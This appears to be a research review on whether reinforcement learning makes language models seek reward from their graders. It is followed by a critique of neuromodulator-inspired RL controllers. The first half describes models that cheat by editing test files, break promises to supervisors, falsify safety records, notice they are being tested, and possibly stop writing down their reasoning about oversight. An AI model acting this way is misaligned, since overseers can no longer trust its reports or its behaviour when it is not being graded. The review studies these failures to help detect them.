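Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt also doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, it recognised the test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

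They therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos and papers written as if a certain claim were true. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference. None showed a model acting on that preference, so the model could not imitate such behavior from the documents.

The first preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

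grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users' preference has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

The two parties have to disagree because models otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

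To check the measure, the group trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please in every comparison. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The results for the user-pleasing version were less convincing, because it slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. This may partly be because the original model already favoured the grader.

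Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained further provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded both for passing unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits, so the measure seems to detect something broader than a learned trick. But the Kimi result shows that a model known to cheat can have a small gap.

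### A growing gap in o3

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run that trained o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between the grader and every other party grew from the first checkpoint to the last, while the gaps between the other parties changed less. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise. The evidence was mixed on more realistic programming exercises, so the result may not apply to everyday work.

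The promise task tests honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
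|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model could falsify safety records.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. This dependence on the grader is worrying because the designer would see good behaviour only where the model expected a grader to reward it.

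The group considered other explanations for the growth, including longer reasoning and later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. The evidence comes from only one training run of one model family.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, examined the model's written reasoning in the same run. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low, so a designer who only counted exploits would have found little sign of a problem.

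Later training may hide the problem without removing it. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, falsification of records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about oversight in that task fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

### No effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate the effect and did not find it. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It was a course project, but vigji published the code, the documents and every test output.

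The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Olmo 3's developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning, whereas the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training. The o3 study followed one run through four stages, while vigji compared Olmo before and after a different run with different tasks. Finally, vigji fine-tuned Olmo through adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while Højmark and colleagues changed all of o3's weights. This last difference is unlikely to be the cause, because Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

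A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one here, because Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training at length before the measure worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup. Olmo does notice tests, and *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that its remarks about being evaluated dropped sharply during preference training and increased again during reinforcement learning. This is compatible with vigji's result, since a model can recognise a test without trying to please its grader. The replication is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 finding.

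### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

One possible cause of reward-seeking is the variety of training tasks. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a local skill that suits the task. Whichever succeeds more often becomes more common, and each improves with use. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become the more common approach if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill doesn't catch up too fast. It can also do so from an equal start if it improves faster.

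With many tasks, the outcome also depends on how well improvements transfer. Suppose every gain in reasoning about reward carries over to every other task at 10% strength, and every gain in a local skill at 1%. When an agent trains on 50 tasks in parallel, reasoning about reward improves 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as fast as it would on one task, while local skills improve only 1.49 times as fast. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, provided the agent trained on enough different tasks, and more tasks were required the rarer it was.

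This conclusion assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also treats the two skills as independent and ignores the effort of the extra reasoning. One commenter objected that if pleasing the grader depends on local skill, the agent may do better to improve that skill directly. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely. Variety may therefore favour general skills of all kinds, most of them welcome. The o3 results don't test the idea, because they compare stages of one run rather than runs that differ in task variety.

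Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use these measurements to compare rival explanations. The team, which also included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could also test the toy model's claim about variety.

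*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) develops a separate framework from the Price equation of evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = selection + transmission

Selection means that outputs with a trait become more common. Transmission means that the same output comes to involve more of the trait, as when a model starts thinking about its grader while writing the same code as before. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps with transmission switched off and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and path of the change varied. For reward-seeking, this suggests measuring before training whether attempts that involve reasoning about the grader already score higher.

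### What each setting could change

A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows where the meta-parameters might enter. Under GRPO, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

Δθ = k × p × A

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is its average advantage over the group, and k is a constant set by the training recipe, including the learning rate. A behaviour in 20% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 grows five times as fast as one in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2. The report's developers found that starting prevalence and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone did.

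Exploration affects p. If no attempt ever involves reasoning about the grader, reward can't strengthen that reasoning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found such a limit in small models (up to 85 million parameters) in a synthetic world. The models adopted a new action only if it succeeded at least once in enough groups of attempts. Below that threshold, training strengthened what the models already did. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar argument about motivations, since reward can evaluate only those the model tries. More exploration could therefore help a model discover reward-seeking or a better alternative, and a later collapse in entropy could fix either one in place.

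The learning rate affects both how fast selection acts and how much the outcome depends on chance. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated a softmax policy with two equally rewarded strategies and a worse one. With exact updates, whichever of the two better strategies started out more common took over, as method A did over method B in the earlier example. With updates from small samples and a high learning rate, identical starting points led to very different outcomes. A lower rate and larger batches made the outcome more predictable, but training may still predictably strengthen the wrong strategy.

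Geodesic's second example has an honest strategy that solves 80% of tasks and a hack that always works. Suppose the model uses the honest strategy in 20% of attempts, hacks in 1% and fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.17, so p × A (with A in units of reward) is 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 for the honest strategy and 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008 for the hack. The honest strategy therefore grows much faster at first. But once the model is honest 99% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, honest attempts score slightly below average and the hack starts to gain. Lowering the learning rate only delays the hack's growth, whereas fixing the reward removes its advantage.

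A longer credit horizon can raise A for plans that pay off later. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training produced more multi-step exploits than myopic training, but the experiments did not measure reward-seeking. Myopic training might leave reward-seeking intact, because MONA's overseer is also a grader, and a model can earn approval by guessing what the overseer likes.

| Proposed link | Evidence so far |
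|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning widens the grader gap | Tested: found in one o3 run, not found in Olmo 3 |
| Learning to cheat widens the grader gap | Tested in two models, with a small effect in one |
| More varied training favours reward-seeking | Predicted by a toy model |
| Exploration determines which behaviours reward can strengthen | Tested in small models; effect on the grader gap inferred |
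| The learning rate changes which strategy takes over | Simulated; effect on the grader gap inferred |
| A longer credit horizon encourages multi-step exploits | Tested with MONA; effect on the grader gap inferred |

### An experiment on one setting

Exploration would be a good setting to test first, because a designer can adjust the entropy target without changing the tasks, the grader or the learning rate. Researchers could train copies of one open-model checkpoint on coding tasks, with entropy targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per token. Each target needs several runs, perhaps five, because chance discoveries can make otherwise identical runs diverge. Stopping every run at the same training reward would prevent faster learning from being mistaken for stronger reward-seeking.

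The researchers would then measure the grader gap in the starting checkpoint and all 15 trained models. Each of these 16 models would need 18 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style features, two directions and three pairs of parties (grader and user, grader and developer, user and developer). Fine-tuning all 288 copies would take roughly 6 billion tokens, at about 20 million tokens per copy.

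When Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning five times, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. If each rate has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the gap on a single feature has a standard deviation of about 3 points. With five runs per target, the average gaps for two targets would have to differ by about 4 points to stand out, even if this were the only noise. The real threshold would be higher, because the repeated runs shared most of their documents and the reinforcement-learning runs would vary too.

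Entropy also creates a problem for the measure itself. Suppose a model values the grader's preferred style 0.5 more than the alternative and chooses by softmax. At an inverse temperature of β = 1, the two copies use comprehensions 62% and 38% of the time, a gap of 24 points. At β = 3 the gap is 64 points, although the preference is the same. The researchers should therefore adjust the sampling temperature so that all the models are equally random on the test tasks. (Greater decisiveness alone can't explain the honesty result in o3, because it would have pushed both early rates further below 50%, and one of them rose to 87%.)

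One additional run should reward the model for editing its tests. If the gap doesn't widen even in that run, the measure probably doesn't work on that model, and a null result in the other runs would mean little. The researchers should also check that the fine-tuned copies recall the invented preferences during tasks, since Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall them when asked but fail to use them in a task.

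If the average gap widens as the entropy target rises, exploration is probably producing reward-seeking behaviour that training then reinforces. If the average gap is the same across targets but runs with the same target end with very different gaps, chance early in training matters more than the setting. The same design would work for the learning rate. To test the credit horizon, the experiment would need tasks with exploits that take several steps, and it should include a MONA version in which the invented documents describe what the overseer approves.

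## Judging where the comparison with the brain fails

Nobody needs neuroscience to run the entropy experiment. A designer can vary the target, measure the grader gap and pick a value without having heard of noradrenaline. A comparison with the brain is useful only if it suggests a setting, a signal or a rule that ordinary tuning would miss. Before relying on one, the designer can check whether

- the chemical changes the same setting, in the same direction, wherever the brain releases it;
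- people who read the same evidence arrive at the same pairing;
- the experiments behind the pairing can tell it apart from its rivals;
- the agent still has that setting when the controller is supposed to adjust it;
- the resulting design beats well-tuned settings that owe nothing to the brain.

If the biology fails these checks, only the algorithm's results can justify using it.

### One chemical, many receptors

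What a neuromodulator does to a cell depends on the cell's receptors, the proteins that detect it. Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* that mice have 14 genes for serotonin receptors, and that the main output cells of the striatum widely use seven of them. Some of these receptors tend to excite a cell and others to inhibit it. They applied dopamine or serotonin to slices of mouse brain and recorded how striatal cells with D1 or D2 dopamine receptors responded.

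| Chemical | Cells with D1 receptors | Cells with D2 receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | More firing | Less firing |
| Serotonin | No significant change | More firing |

Drugs that block the 2A and 2C serotonin receptors eliminated serotonin's effect on the D2 cells. The researchers then disabled the gene for the 2C receptor in one cell type at a time and gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in a particular place. Cocaine raises both serotonin and dopamine. Mice that lacked the receptor on D2 cells came to prefer that place more than control mice did. Disabling the gene in D1 cells made no difference.

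"More serotonin" therefore doesn't specify which receptors to activate or where in the brain. *A Role for Serotonin in Modulating Opposing Drive and Brake Circuits* (2022) reviews studies of drugs that activate serotonin 2C receptors. The drugs made animals more impulsive in some studies and less impulsive in others, probably because some of them also act on 2A receptors. One drug increased impulsivity when it reached the whole body but had no effect when experimenters infused it into the anterior cingulate cortex.

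A neuromodulator's effect also depends on the brain region where it acts. Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018), in *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward*, found that serotonin neurons reduced responding for reward through their connections to the ventral tegmental area but not those to the nucleus accumbens. Avery and Krichmar report that in the prefrontal cortex tonic dopamine acts mainly on D1 receptors and phasic dopamine on D2 receptors, the reverse of the usual account of the striatum.

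*The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control* (2020) linked goal-directed rather than habitual choice in people to lower levels of a serotonin marker in part of the prefrontal cortex and higher levels in the putamen, part of the striatum. These are only correlations, and the putamen result was not specific to reward once the researchers took losses into account.

Within one nucleus, dopamine neurons also vary in how steeply they discount future rewards and how optimistic their reward predictions are, and serotonin neurons vary in how they respond to events. *Serotonergic activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus* (Hubert, 2025) proposes that serotonin neurons signal a state prediction error, the mismatch between the state an animal expected next and the one it encountered. This error has many components, whereas the reward prediction error δ is a single number.

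In mice moving along a virtual corridor, serotonin activity rose at new images, faded quickly, and rose again as the mice learned which images predicted reward. Hubert's model reproduced that sequence. If the model is right, serotonin helps the animal learn how its surroundings work and is not a meta-parameter. Like the prospective value code, the model is an alternative to the discount-factor account.

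A designer who wanted to copy this would have to give each unit a separate sensitivity to every signal it receives. Four signals reaching 1,000 units would require 4,000 sensitivities, whereas much of the appeal of Doya's proposal was that it needed only a handful of numbers.

### Chemicals that work together

Doya expected the four systems to interact, but he still assigned each a separate role in his table. In parts of the striatum, dopamine and serotonin seem to share a role. In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025) bred mice in which they could control both dopamine and serotonin neurons. A reward raised dopamine signalling in the nucleus accumbens and lowered serotonin signalling. Blunting either response impaired learning modestly, while blunting both disrupted it severely. Artificially producing both responses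 reinforced behaviour more strongly than producing either alone.

The dip in serotonin strengthened learning, which is difficult to reconcile with serotonin acting as γ. Lowering γ at the moment of reward would shrink δ if the next state had a positive value and leave δ unchanged if the next state had a value of zero, so it would not strengthen learning in either case.

The finding may not extend far beyond this region. Robert Malenka, who led the study, doubts it is a general principle, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine 'gas pedal' and serotonin 'brake' team up to accelerate learning*. The article also reports that the mice drank less sugar water when the researchers blunted both signals, so they may have learned less partly because they enjoyed the reward less. *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions* (2024) describes dopamine and serotonin as sometimes opposing each other and sometimes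 acting together in the dorsal striatum. Drugs that reach the whole brain would mix these effects, which may be why *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* found no simple opposition in people.

Acetylcholine may determine what a burst of dopamine does. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes a 2026 study by Hee Jae Jang and colleagues at New York University, who measured both chemicals in the dorsomedial striatum of rats working for water. The size of a dopamine rise predicted the rats' behaviour on later trials when it came just after a dip in acetylcholine, but not when it came just before one. When the rise coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rats moved. These timings often differed by only tens of milliseconds. In the learning equation, the same dopamine burst could therefore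 have a positive α or an α of zero.

These results support Doya's link between acetylcholine and learning, but learning went with less acetylcholine rather than more. Two other studies agree. In *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* (2025), acetylcholine dips in rats matched the term that sets the learning rate in some models of attention. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* (2024) found that a pause in the firing of acetylcholine neurons was critical when animals had to reverse what they had learned. But acetylcholine can also rise when animals adapt. In *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility*, Sarpong, Pass and colleagues (2025) saw acetylcholine increase widely when an expected reward did not come, and the increase predicted that the mouse would switch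 its choice.

There is also evidence against a general gating rule. In *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 acetylcholine neurons in 12 rats and found that pauses in the neurons' firing did not coincide with dopamine prediction errors. When a sound signaled a reward, dopamine release rose in the ventral striatum and 16 of 23 neurons there fired more, compared with only 2 of 44 in the dorsomedial striatum. The dopamine measurements came from other rats, so the researchers could not compare the two chemicals trial by trial as Jang's group could.

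Location may explain part of the disagreement. Bouabid, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement*, found that opposite changes in dopamine and acetylcholine were concentrated in one part of the mouse striatum. Dopamine changed first there, an order that had no link to learning in Jang's rats. *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics* (2025) also reports that acetylcholine changes in opposite directions in different regions.

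Acetylcholine can in turn make dopamine fibres release dopamine without a signal from their cell bodies, at least in brain slices and under artificial stimulation (Miller-Hansen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Thalamus orchestrates local acetylcholine-dependent dopamine release in the learning striatum*). The firing of dopamine neurons may therefore be an incomplete guide to the dopamine a region receives. Gating is plausible in some parts of the striatum, but the evidence does not yet support a single rule for designers to copy.

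### Different designers, different mappings

The biology does not settle the mapping, since designers who read it build different controllers. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for agents based on language models, in which one component has a channel for each of the four neuromodulators. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes a different mapping.

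| Neuromodulator | Doya | Bering | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | Exploration | Prediction error |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Patience in consolidating memories | Discount factor and decision thresholds |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Learning rate | How sharply attention focuses |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Attention to new information | How sharply attention focuses |

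ZenBrain's choices are striking because they depart from the familiar sources it cites. Bering cites the 1997 paper by Schultz and colleagues, the classic case for linking dopamine to δ, but uses dopamine to control exploration. Noradrenaline controls the learning rate, although Bering cites Aston-Jones and Cohen, whose theory links it to exploration.

The choice of mapping would change how the agent behaves after a surprise. Suppose an agent has a learning rate α of 0.1 and an inverse temperature β of 1, values two actions at 1 and 2, and doubles its noradrenaline signal after a surprise. Under Doya's mapping, β rises to 2, and the agent picks the action it rates higher 88% of the time instead of 73%. Under the reversed relation in Lee and colleagues' agent, β would fall. If it halves to 0.5, the agent picks that action 62% of the time. Under ZenBrain's mapping, the agent still picks it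 73% of the time but learns twice as fast. If the action it rates higher has in fact become the worse one, the agent will at first choose wrongly more often under Doya's mapping than under the other two.

Neuroscientists also disagree about what serotonin does, and their disagreement is better evidence about the brain than two engineering papers, whose authors could have misread a clear literature. Serotonin has been linked to the discount factor, the value forecast and the state prediction error. Neuroscientists have also proposed that tonic serotonin tracks the average rate of punishment and so slows an animal down, as *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (2022) describes. Each chemical affects several aspects of learning and choice, so a designer can find real support for many pairings, and a citation for one does not rule out the others.

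ZenBrain does not test its mapping. Bering reports that no other part of the production system uses the four outputs, and the published benchmark scores come from a separate retrieval component.

### When different settings produce the same choices

Much of the human evidence comes from fitting the learning rate α and the inverse temperature β to people's choices, which can make the two hard to tell apart. Suppose a person values two options at 0, tries one and receives a reward of 1, which raises its value to α. Under softmax, the log-odds of choosing it again (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal β times the difference in value, or αβ. A slow learner with consistent choices (α = 0.1, β = 10) and a fast learner with noisy choices (α = 0.5, β = 2) both have log-odds of 1, so each has a 73% chance of choosing it again.

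A second reward on the same option raises its value to α + α(1 − α), and the log-odds become

αβ(2 − α)

Now α also matters separately from the product. The log-odds are 1.9 for the slow learner and 1.5 for the fast one.

| Outcomes of the option so far | α = 0.1, β = 10 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 73% | 73% |
| Two rewards | 87% | 82% |
| One reward, then none | 71% | 62% |
| Ten rewards | 99.9% | 88% |

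Even after two rewards, an experimenter would need about 380 choices from each learner for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

A realistic drug effect can be much harder to identify. Suppose a person starts with α = 0.1 and β = 10, and a drug halves one of them. After one reward, the log-odds of choosing the rewarded option are 0.5 in either case. After two rewards, the person chooses it 72.6% of the time if the drug halved α and 72.1% if it halved β. Telling these apart by the same standard would take more than 60,000 choices per condition. After ten rewards in a row, the figures are 98.2% and 96.3%, and about 570 choices would be enough. However, tasks that reverse the odds every 10 to 30 trials rarely produce such runs.

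Real studies estimate α and β more accurately than these single comparisons because they fit all of a person's choices together. The errors in the two estimates still tend to offset each other, so a fit that puts α too low will often put β too high. This matters for Doya's mapping, which assigns the two parameters to different neuromodulators, because a study may report that a drug changed β and left α alone when the reverse is true. Choices also cannot separate β from how much people value the reward, which is a third unknown in the product.

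Researchers can check for this by simulating choices from known settings, with the same number of trials as their study, and seeing whether the fit recovers those settings. They can also compare a model in which the drug changes only α with one in which it changes only β. If the two fit equally well, the study supports a drug effect on choice but not on a particular setting. Asking people what reward they expect is more direct. After the first reward, the slow learner should answer 0.1 and the fast learner 0.5, whatever their β.

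### Animals keep learning, but most language models stop

Even a correct mapping would be useless for controlling an agent that lacks the setting in question. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) points out that animals learn throughout life, while most deployed AI systems stop learning from experience when training ends. Developers usually train a language model first on text and then with feedback or rewards, and the weights are then fixed when people use it.

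| Quantity | During reinforcement learning | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The training program computes it, or a similar signal, from rewards | Absent, unless a separate system keeps scoring the outputs |
| α | Scales each change to the weights | Absent for the weights, though an external memory can have its own update rate |
| γ | Sets the weight of later rewards | Absent, though limits on tokens, tool calls and turns restrict how long the model can work |
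| β | Affects which answers the model tries | Available as the inverse of the sampling temperature |

Sampling temperature is the closest match. Raising it makes the model's choice of tokens more random, as lowering β does, without changing what the model has learned.

Such a control can still have a large effect. Zhang, Herman and Chao (2026), in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, trained a brain-inspired network on sequences of events, fixed its weights and let it generate its own sequences. Without noise, the network fell into loops. One trained copy produced rare events too often, and another too seldom. Moderate noise brought the frequencies close to the true ones, while too much noise degraded the sequences. The study is about the brain, but temperature could likewise change how often a language model produces a rare answer it has already learned.

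A model can also adapt to a conversation from its context, much as a recurrent network can learn a new task with frozen weights. Designers influence this through the history and documents they supply rather than by setting a learning rate α. An external memory comes closer to having a learning rate. ZenBrain's design multiplies the mismatch between a stored fact and new information by 1 + 0.3N − 0.2S, where N and S are the noradrenaline and serotonin levels. If the raw mismatch is 0.28 and both levels are 0.5, the result is 0.294 and the system edits part of the memory. If N rises to 1, the result is 0.336, which is above the threshold of 0.3 for integrating the new information more fully.

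An animal's reward also depends on its bodily needs. Water is worth more to a thirsty mouse, and a signal that tracks energy reserves can sensibly change how much the mouse explores. A language model has no such needs, and a grader's score for a correct answer does not depend on how recently the model got another answer right.

Evolution has also tuned the animal's controllers over many generations. Zador and colleagues note that it gives brains useful structure before they learn anything. For an AI system, the closest counterpart is the developer's search over many training runs. Evolution selected its settings for particular bodies and surroundings, so there is no reason to expect the same numerical values to suit an agent whose steps are tokens or video frames. The comparison with the brain is more appropriate for a robot or software agent that keeps learning from rewards while it works.

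### Testing whether the analogy helps

Defenders of the approach can accept most of these objections. Li and colleagues argue that standard training applies much the same update rule everywhere, and that the brain's control over when and where to learn is worth copying even in simplified form. They suggest pairing an ordinary network with a second one that modulates it. Each connection in the first network changes by an amount proportional to

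activity of the two units it connects × M

where M is the modulating signal. Setting M to 0 blocks learning, and doubling M doubles the change. M can differ between parts of the network, and the second network can learn how to set it. No chemical then needs to have a single job, so diverse receptors are no objection. But the biology then contributes only the general idea of modulation, and Doya's particular pairings do no work.

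Zador and colleagues add that neuroscience has inspired major advances in AI, including convolutional networks. Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. For example, engineers were using distributional values before anyone looked for them in dopamine neurons.

*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning* (2025) is a closer test of the defenders' claim. In this model of the striatum, pauses in acetylcholine open brief windows for learning after an action, so that a reward changes only the connections involved in that action. The model became increasingly competitive with Q-learning as tasks grew more complex. This result is encouraging for an account of the brain, but it gives engineers little reason to switch from Q-learning. Q-learning with a table of values already has much of this selectivity, because it updates only the value of the action the agent took.

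A fair test of a brain-inspired controller needs several comparisons, since beating a badly tuned agent proves little.

| Alternative to the controller | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| The best fixed settings | Adjusting the settings adds nothing on these tasks |
| The best simple schedule | The settings should change with time but need not respond to events |
| The controller's settings replayed from another run | Their usual course matters more than their response to events |
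| The same controller with its signals swapped | Adaptation may help, but the biological pairing does not matter |

In the swapped version, the signal that controlled α would control β, and the signal that controlled β would control α, after the designer rescales both to suitable ranges. Every method should get the same tuning budget. If the controller has three parameters of its own and the designer tries five values of each, that makes 125 combinations. A fixed agent with only α and β should get about as many, such as an 11-by-11 grid.

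The designer should tune on one set of tasks and test on another with different reward scales and rates of change. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, each method needs about 63 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

The tests should also include hard conditions. In Bering's simulation, removing any one of 14 of the 15 components did not seem to reduce quality under moderate load. When Bering made memories fade faster and increased the number of facts and queries, removing nine of the components consistently reduced quality. This shows that an easy test can miss a useful component, though not that the real components work, because the simulation used simplified stand-ins. A controller that performs only as well as fixed settings in a stable task should therefore also be tested in a task that changes often. If it outperforms fixed settings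 there and the swapped version does so by as much, the designer can keep the adaptation and drop the claim that it works because it pairs signals as the brain does.
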